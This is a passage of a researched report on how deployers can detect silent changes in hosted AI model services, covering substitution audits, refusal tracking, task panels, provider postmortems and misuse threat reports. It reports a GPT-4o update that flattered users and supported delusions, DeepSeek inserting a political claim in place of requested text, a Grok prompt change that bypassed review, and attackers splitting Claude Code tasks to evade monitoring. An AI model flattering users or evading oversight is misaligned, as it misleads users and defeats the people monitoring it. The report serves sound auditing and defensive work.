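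| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the tracked endpoints served such models, but the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1. A deployer can compare an endpoint with the published weights, but the host can still change what it serves.

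The zero for OpenAI is informative. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes a year, its endpoints would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3% if changes occur independently. However, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year, and the alarm rule ignores small changes. The zero for DeepSeek is almost uninformative because it covers one endpoint for about a month.

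In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change.

### Border inputs on 53 endpoints

In their later study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days using border inputs, which are prompts for which the most likely next tokens tie. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days and found them in eight endpoints.

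That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the hourly study. The two studies used different endpoints and rules, and with only eight events the true rate could be between about one and five a year. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for a service the studies didn't include.

One of the eight changes matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. According to the changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size, on 29 January 2026. Two more of the changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, so Chauvin and colleagues suspect the other two hosts made a similar swap.

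A provider's record therefore confirms one of the 45 suspected changes in the two studies. The other 44 may also be real, since both rules flag only large or lasting differences. In the hourly study, two changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so they are unlikely to be chance fluctuations. But a real change can still be unimportant. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text.

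The number of missed changes is harder to estimate because nobody outside the providers has a list of the changes actually made. Experiments with deliberately altered models can measure misses, but they can't reproduce the traffic and hardware of a commercial service.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

An official API can serve as a reference for checking a relay that claims to sell the same model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in their audit of unofficial resellers. They had traced 17 services to 187 research papers, and tested three of them between September and December 2025. They chose the three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, so the results can't be extended to the other 14. All three sold the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints.

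The researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of queries and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. Model equality testing, which compares whole answers, found a difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons. It found a difference in 19 of 22 comparisons for one service, 14 of 22 for another and 7 of 22 for the third.

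Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch, so 11 mismatches can't be due to chance. But the check didn't cover everything a reseller might do, such as adding a system prompt, which can change a model's answers without any substitution.

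Six of the 11 individual matches point to a smaller or less capable model, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini. The other five point to a larger model, a newer one or an older version of the same one. For instance, one service sold GPT-5-mini but its answers looked like GPT-5's, a swap that a dishonest reseller would usually have little reason to make.

Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 had fingerprints closest to that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition where Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as GLM-4-9B, scored 3%. The fingerprints may therefore have identified the wrong substitute, even if the endpoints did differ from GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof.

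A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same quality, either. All three resellers sold a model that LLMmap identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions from US medical licensing exams, the official API scored 84% and all three resellers about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, but they couldn't verify this. The resellers' models also appeared safer than the official one, so a researcher who tested Gemini through them would have got the wrong safety figure. Under one type of jailbreak, the official API's answers scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the resellers' about 0.67.

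Price did not predict quality in this small sample. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, and the others can switch suppliers at any time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a few identity probes daily or every few thousand requests, and storing every raw response so others can check it later.

### Tracking refusals

A service can also change which topics it refuses to discuss. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which tracks refusals on 421 topics, from gun policy to censorship in China. Every two weeks it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so the subject is the most likely reason for a refusal, and they use the same version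 of each page every time.

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, DeepSeek about 2.6% and GPT-5 1.2%. Refusal rates varied widely by topic. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on subjects that China censors, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them.

Refusal rates on some topics changed suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. These percentages are based on few pages, and GPT-5's rise came from only two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With 421 topics and several models, a few such jumps will occur by chance, particularly because GPT-4.1 sometimes refused to repeat a page that it repeated at other times.

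Dai and colleagues therefore sent GPT-4.1 four of the pages another 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and gave evasive answers the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular runs. A page with a 75% refusal rate would pass three runs in a row less than 2% of the time, so a series of earlier passes suggests a real increase. But the researchers had no comparable set of 100 runs from before the change. They conclude that refusals probably increased, and they treat possible links to a Texas abortion bill and the war in Gaza as speculation.

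Refusals are hard to count because their wording can change from one model to the next. AI Watchman looks for error codes and for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected by reading each model's first set of answers. They had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. A monitor that kept the old list would have missed many of GPT-5's refusals and wrongly reported a fall in the refusal rate.

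The reasons given in a model's refusals are also unreliable. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text. The researchers retried those requests with shortened pages and counted the ones that still failed. But GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, although it repeated longer pages more than 380 times in the data up to early September 2025. The subject may have caused the refusal, or the model may simply have been inconsistent about length. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

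The biggest problem is that AI Watchman's refusal rate leaves out partial refusals, such as when a model offers a summary, omits a passage or stops halfway to ask whether to continue. In another example, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". If a provider trains a model to give partial answers instead of refusing, the measured rate falls even if users get no more of what they asked for. This may partly explain GPT-5's low rate, because OpenAI has deliberately moved away from plain refusals.

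Dai and colleagues developed classifiers for partial refusals but left them out of the regular system because checking the classifiers meant reading hundreds of answers by hand. Since this task asks for an exact copy, a simpler approach would be to measure how much of the page the service returns. That would catch summaries and omissions, but it would also count ordinary copying errors. A deployer whose users ask open questions couldn't use this measure, because there is no original text to compare the answers with.

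Cost limits how often anyone can repeat the test. One run costs about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly runs of all three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and repeating every request 100 times would cost 100 times as much.

### A deployer's own task panel

A deployer can learn more about its own risks from a panel, a fixed set of its own tasks that it reruns at regular intervals. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, similarly suggests that hospitals test each new version of an AI system on a fixed dataset, update that dataset when necessary, and compare the system's predictions with what happened to patients.

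The furniture shop could take 340 past conversations, remove the names and write down the correct outcome for each. That many should be enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. The shop would then run them through the complete assistant, with its tools connected to a test copy of the order system so that nobody gets a real refund. It should run the set twice, once with a stored copy of the returns policy and once with the current one. If accuracy falls only with the current policy, the cause is probably in the shop's own documents.

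The shop has to update its panel when its business changes, for example by adding tasks when it starts selling sofas or correcting the expected answers when it shortens its return period. It can run the old and new panels side by side once, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the questions for a change in the service.

A short program can check whether a refund went to the right order for the right amount, but a person or another model has to judge whether an explanation was clear and polite. A person would need more than 11 hours to grade 340 answers at two minutes each, so many deployers would prefer an AI grader. But if the grader is also a rented model, it can change too.

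Let p be the true share of good answers, r the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. The panel's score is then

score = p r + (1 − p) f

Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are good, and the grader passes 98% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The score is 89.2%. After an update, the grader becomes stricter and passes only 93% of good answers, and still 10% of bad ones. The score falls to 84.7% although the assistant hasn't changed, and the drop is almost the same as the one the shop built the panel to detect.

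To tell the two apart, the shop can keep a set of old answers that people have already graded and have the grader mark them again at every run. In this example, the grader would now pass fewer of the good ones, even though these answers can't have changed. The shop can then correct the score:

p = (score − f) / (r − f) = (0.847 − 0.10) / (0.93 − 0.10) = 0.90

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f. With 200 good answers in the stored set, r would be uncertain by almost two percentage points, which is a lot when the shop is looking for a drop of five. Having the current grader mark the previous run's answers and the new ones together, in random order, may be better because both sets are then held to the same standard. This still fails if the grader has a bias that matches the change, for example if it scores longer answers higher and the assistant has become wordier.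 An open-weight grader on the shop's own machine avoids unexpected updates, but it can have such biases too.

*Anna* describes a plan of this kind for classifiers that work with veterinary records. At regular intervals, such as every six months, GPT-4o compares the classifiers' predictions with the animals' final diagnoses. An expert reviews every case that GPT-4o marks as a mismatch, and people also check a sample of its verdicts. The expert would notice the extra mismatches if GPT-4o became too strict, but only the sample could show that it had become too lenient. The sample therefore has to include enough of the cases that GPT-4o passed.

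### Following a purchased tool to its outcomes

The most direct check on a purchased tool is to compare its output with what happened afterwards. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a widely used clinical tool from Epic Systems, which is not a language model. The tool estimates a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. The researchers followed its second version after installation at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient visits, and compared its scores with standard clinical criteria for sepsis.

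The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have missed many cases or overwhelmed its staff with alerts.

Even the 60% figure overstates the tool's performance. On Epic's advice, the study left out scores from a patient's first hour when there was no blood count yet, and it excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the tool would have given advance warning of only about 42% of all cases there.

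The old version kept scoring the same patients as the new one, but without sending alerts. The new version did better at every site, and a change in the patients can't explain the difference because both versions scored the same people. Deployers of language models could run the same comparison while both versions are available, but few could once the provider has withdrawn the old one.

Outcome data can make a useful alert look like a false alarm, because a doctor who responds to it may treat an infection early and prevent the predicted sepsis. Wong and colleagues partly addressed this by also calculating the AUC using only predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, which lowered it slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Their figures also combine results from each site's whole study period of two to 17 months, so they can't show whether accuracy declined from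 month to month.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration runs itself. It warns that hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing care might see more. A new setting can also affect a model immediately. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 sites, the data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

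### Which method notices which change

For the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results depended heavily on the test used. All three services passed the identity check, but the medical questions showed a drop of 47 percentage points. Model equality testing found no difference on competition mathematics but rejected all three services on both sets of harmful requests. A deployer that had run only the identity check and the mathematics test would have concluded that the service was fine.

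The table applies the same comparison to changes that the furniture shop might face.

| Change | Small fixed probes | Panel of the shop's tasks | Refusal tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights that do the work equally well | Probably an alarm | No clear change | A change only if refusals shift |
| Same model with less reasoning | Possibly nothing | Lower scores on difficult tasks | Usually nothing |
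| Stricter filter on one subject | Nothing, unless a probe touches the subject | A drop only if the panel covers it | More refusals on that subject |
| Summaries in place of full answers | Possibly nothing | Failed tasks, if the grader checks for completeness | Nothing, if it counts only explicit refusals |
| Customers with harder questions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing on fixed prompts |

All three methods miss the last change because they send the same requests every time. To notice it, the shop has to look at its real conversations and their outcomes, such as how many customers write again about the same order or dispute the charge with their bank. These figures arrive late and can change for many reasons, but they don't depend on whether the shop chose the right test questions.

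## Case reports of services whose behaviour changed

Outside measurements can show that a service's answers changed, but seldom why. A provider can check its own records of what it deployed and when, and after some incidents it publishes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong. Several of these postmortems give enough detail to work out which layer of the service changed, how many requests the change affected, who noticed it first and why the provider's tests missed it.

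### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic introduced three separate faults into its Claude service in August 2025. The first, on 5 August, caused its router to start sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread load among its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

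A deployer with a small test could easily have missed this. If the router misdirects a share s of requests, each independently of the others, the chance that ten requests include at least one misdirected one is

1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

The routing was sticky, so the requests were not independent, and the true chance of getting at least one affected answer in ten requests lay between two extremes. If the requests had been independent, the chance would have been about 8% at the start, when s was 0.8%, and about 83% at the peak, when s was 16%. If all ten had gone to the same server, it would have been only 0.8% at the start and 16% at the peak, although an unlucky tester would then have got ten affected answers instead of one or two.

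A tester could have encountered the fault without noticing it. Someone sending ten requests a day from 5 to 28 August would have sent 240. If each request was routed independently, there was an 85% chance that at least one would go to the wrong server, but the expected number was only two, and two slightly worse answers among 240 would be hard to notice. Anthropic's own evaluations also did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

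The risk also depended on where a deployer bought access. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, where a test of ten requests had less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of encountering the fault. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and had extended it to all its own platforms and Google's by 16 September.

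The second fault was much easier to see. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips, and the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A deployer can run a similar check on every live answer with very little computation. The furniture shop, for instance, could flag any reply that contains Thai script when the customer wrote in English.

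The third fault emerged when Anthropic removed a workaround for an older one. In December 2024, it had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the rounding problem itself and removed the workaround, unaware that it also masked an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. They reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing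 matching complaints from users. They also reversed it for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they never reproduced the fault there.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing error that pre-release tests cannot.

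### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's next postmortem covers three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed to freeze. In its tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The company told users about the change in a dialog inside the product. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, although most left the setting at medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, after 34 days.

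The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well. The model continued with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

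This bug had gone unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by staff. It affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers failed to reproduce it even on public versions of the software. They later ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, and it found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

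On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A deployer would struggle to measure such a small effect. If 3% means a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, the shop's panel of 340 tasks would probably not detect it.

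Tests that called the model directly through the API would have found none of the three changes. Suppose a software company sent the same probes to Opus 4.6 through the API every hour. Each probe set its own effort level, so Claude Code's new default didn't affect it. The probes also contained no earlier reasoning to delete and didn't include Claude Code's system prompt. The requests and the model stayed the same, so even a perfect change test would have detected nothing while the company's programmers worked with a worse tool.

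The company could have noticed the changes only by running its tasks through the public version of Claude Code itself, with the default settings. To notice the deleted reasoning, it would also have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. Anthropic's staff often used a different build, and Anthropic now wants more of them to use the public one.

The changes overlapped, which made diagnosis harder. From 26 March to 7 April, Claude Code had both the lower effort setting and the reasoning bug. A user who tried it again on 8 April to see whether restoring the default had helped could still run into the bug and conclude that it had not.

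Users who had stored traces could investigate without preparing a test in advance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had begun to edit before researching the problem more often, and that it reasoned less. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes that Anthropic found.

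InfoQ also reports complaints that Anthropic's account leaves out. Some users said Claude Code sent tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Another user said the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

### An update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, although it had done well in most of the company's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The cause was in the model's weights, as OpenAI had changed several parts of the training, for example by rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up. It believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial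 alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts.

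OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the old version. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By the time of the rollback, many people had publicly complained that the model was flattering them and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025).

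User approval was a misleading signal here, because people may prefer an answer that agrees with them. If the furniture shop's assistant started telling every customer that a small scratch deserves a full refund, its ratings would probably rise. The shop would notice the problem only by comparing the refunds with its policy.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Changing a system prompt can alter a service's behaviour overnight without new training. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had several such incidents in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI lets users read the prompt, so they could see the instruction directly instead of inferring it from Grok's answers. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI executive, Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee for the line and said the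 company removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation. For a few hours the bot kept bringing up "white genocide". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to an account that had asked about a baseball player's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and that the company promised further checks.

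Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the July incident began when an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July added outdated instructions on how the bot should interpret users' posts. xAI noticed the unwanted answers the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Users who checked a published prompt might not have found the cause, because the instructions came in through an upstream program.

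Repairs can also change a service's behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI rewrote the system prompt of its new model, Grok 4, after the model had sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion when users asked for its own. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm because a provider has just fixed a fault.

### Status notices from 2026

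Providers describe many incidents in only a few lines on a status page. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. According to the updates collected in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), it applied a remedy about eight hours later and declared the incident over after 32 hours, without naming a cause.

Notices from the second half of the year were just as vague at first. On 13 October, OpenAI announced degraded performance of GPT-6.1 Sol in its programming agent Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode, according to Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI opened another notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for three parts of its API. The first updates gave neither the cause nor the share of requests affected. A deployer whose own monitor had raised an alarm at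 the time would have learned that the problem probably lay with OpenAI, but not whether the answers had become worse or only slower.

A notice of "degraded performance" can refer to service errors rather than a change in how a model behaves. On 27 November, Anthropic posted a notice entitled *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), but the updates describe an increase in errors. Six minutes after the first update, Anthropic reported that it had deployed a fix. A deployer that recorded every such notice as behaviour drift would also count ordinary outages.

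### The incidents compared

The table gives the time from each change to its repair, not from the first complaint.

| Incident | Layer | Share affected | First signal | Time to repair | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | No figure | Users who read the prompt | No figure | No explanation |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | All of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Expert testers before launch, users and internal data after it | About 5 days; prompt change after 3 | No test for sycophancy |
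| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | No figure | Strange public replies | Hours | Someone got around the review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplies instructions | No figure | Unwanted replies the next morning | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot | No explanation |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Router | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at peak | User complaints | 30 days to the first fix, 42 to most platforms | Noisy evaluations; Claude recovered from mistakes |
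| Claude output corruption, August 2025 | Server configuration | No figure | No clear record | 8 days | No test for unexpected characters |
| Claude compiler fault, August 2025 | Compiler and token selection | No figure | Faults in Haiku 3.5, then complaints about Opus 3 | 9–10 days for Haiku 3.5, 17–18 for Opus 3 | Fault came and went with batch size |
| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Harness | Users on the default setting | User complaints | 34 days | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
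| Claude Code reasoning, March 2026 | Harness | Sessions resumed after an hour | User complaints | 15 days | Rare condition; another change suppressed the bug |
| Claude Code brevity, April 2026 | System prompt in the harness | Users of three models | Broader evaluation during the investigation | 4 days | First set of evaluations too narrow |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | No information | "Some users" | User reports | 8 hours to a remedy, 32 to the all-clear | No explanation |

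Providers reacted fastest when many people could see a striking change. Grok's political replies continued for hours, while faults that affected some sessions or a small share of requests lasted for weeks. But monitors can miss short incidents. The four-day rule that Chauvin and colleagues used with border inputs would have missed the Grok incidents of May and July.

The table can't show how often services change or how long a typical fault lasts, because it includes only faults that a provider found and disclosed. Faults that nobody finds have no repair date and are left out, which makes the delays before repair look shorter than they are.

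After complaints in autumn 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated and reported its findings in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and colleagues. The team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline, and blamed gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (2026), by the user johnzfitch, another fault had been in the command-line program since a release on 1 October 2025. The user reported its cause and a way to reproduce it on 8 January 2026, and dates the fix to the following day, 100 days after the release.

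Some changes also build up over several versions. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts how an engineer noticed in April 2026 that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. Two days later, OpenAI traced the habit to rewards used in training and found that it had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. A deployer that compares each version only with the one before may never see a jump, so it should also compare against answers saved from a much older version. This habit was easy to notice because the word was so odd, but a similar tendency to prefer one supplier or one kind of table could have gone on for much longer.

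Finally, the companies wrote these accounts about themselves. Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it or the shares and dates in the table.

### Complaints as a signal

Users complained before Anthropic's tests found the misrouting, and again before the company understood what was wrong with Claude Code. But a fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from complaints. Suppose a deployer normally gets 100 complaints a week, and a misrouted request is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to cause a complaint. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the weekly total to about 107, well within ordinary variation, while misrouting 16% would raise it to 244. The real complaint rates are unknown, but this probably explains why Anthropic saw nothing unusual in early August and a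 spike at the end of the month.

A large provider gets so many complaints that random variation is unlikely to hide a 7% rise, but complaints also increase for other reasons, above all when the provider releases a new model. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected reactions from the two days around the launch of Claude Fable 5.1, which some paying users called a step backwards and others defended. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) described mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Such complaints about new models matter to a deployer deciding whether to upgrade, but they don't indicate a fault in a service that was supposed to stay the same.

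Users of the same model can also contradict each other. In the forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one person reported that GPT-5.5 ignored instructions at its highest reasoning setting, while another GPT-5.5 user had noticed no decline. Both could be right if a fault affects only some servers or settings, as several in the table did. Or one of them may have given the model harder tasks. The person who started another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, acknowledged that the impression was subjective and that they had no solid evidence for it.

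A complaint is much more useful when somebody can reproduce the problem. Anthropic credits its repairs in April 2026 to users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. A deployer can automatically attach the time, model name, harness version and full trace to each complaint. The furniture shop could then send the same request 20 times to see whether the bad answer returns, or compare the trace with one from a month earlier.

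People complain about a bad answer only if they see it and recognise it as bad. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer working directly with the agent notices a drop in quality at once, but in an automated pipeline the drop can go unnoticed until three tasks later. Similarly, if the shop's assistant wrongly refuses a refund to customers who don't know the returns policy, many will believe it and never complain, so the shop has to check a sample of the conversations that nobody complained about.

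## What records of real misuse show

Researchers wrote or staged most of the attacks in the experiments on misuse. AI companies also publish threat reports about real users they have caught breaking their rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including computer break-ins, propaganda, surveillance and romance fraud. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

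### Signals that exposed real campaigns

Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. A separate program split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security, so each session seemed innocent. Anthropic recognised the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In a November 2025 account, the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and said it had first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and warned the targets. Brown and colleagues designed their cross-account monitor to make such connections sooner, but they have tested it only on simulated traffic.

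In another case, Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake local news sites, which more than 250 fake accounts on X then promoted. Investigators could trace the sites to a single operator because the agency had registered all the domains within ten weeks and hosted the sites on one shared system. The sites also published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Investigators could not have identified the network from the conversations with Claude alone, because honest publishers also ask models to rewrite articles.

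Blocked requests can also be useful leads, and a provider that dismisses flags on them as false alarms can miss misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked every exchange in which someone asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The company investigated anyway, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

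Other cases start with a tip. The September report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic traced one after hearing from researchers who study the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and another after OpenAI reported repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Anthropic credits two of the others to internal detections and five to its own investigations, but does not always name the first clue. Tips between companies are valuable because these groups seldom stay on one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains. One Chinese influence operator also used more than one AI model, so each provider could see only part of the work.

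Sometimes the volume of requests is suspicious. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. But Google also found that attackers mostly use models for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do, so most attackers produce no such obvious pattern.

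The table lists some of the better-documented campaigns. The durations are incomplete because the companies often give only the period they examined.

| Campaign | Published signal | Known duration or scale | Response and aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Evidence connected across sessions | About 30 targets; ten-day investigation | Bans and warnings to targets |
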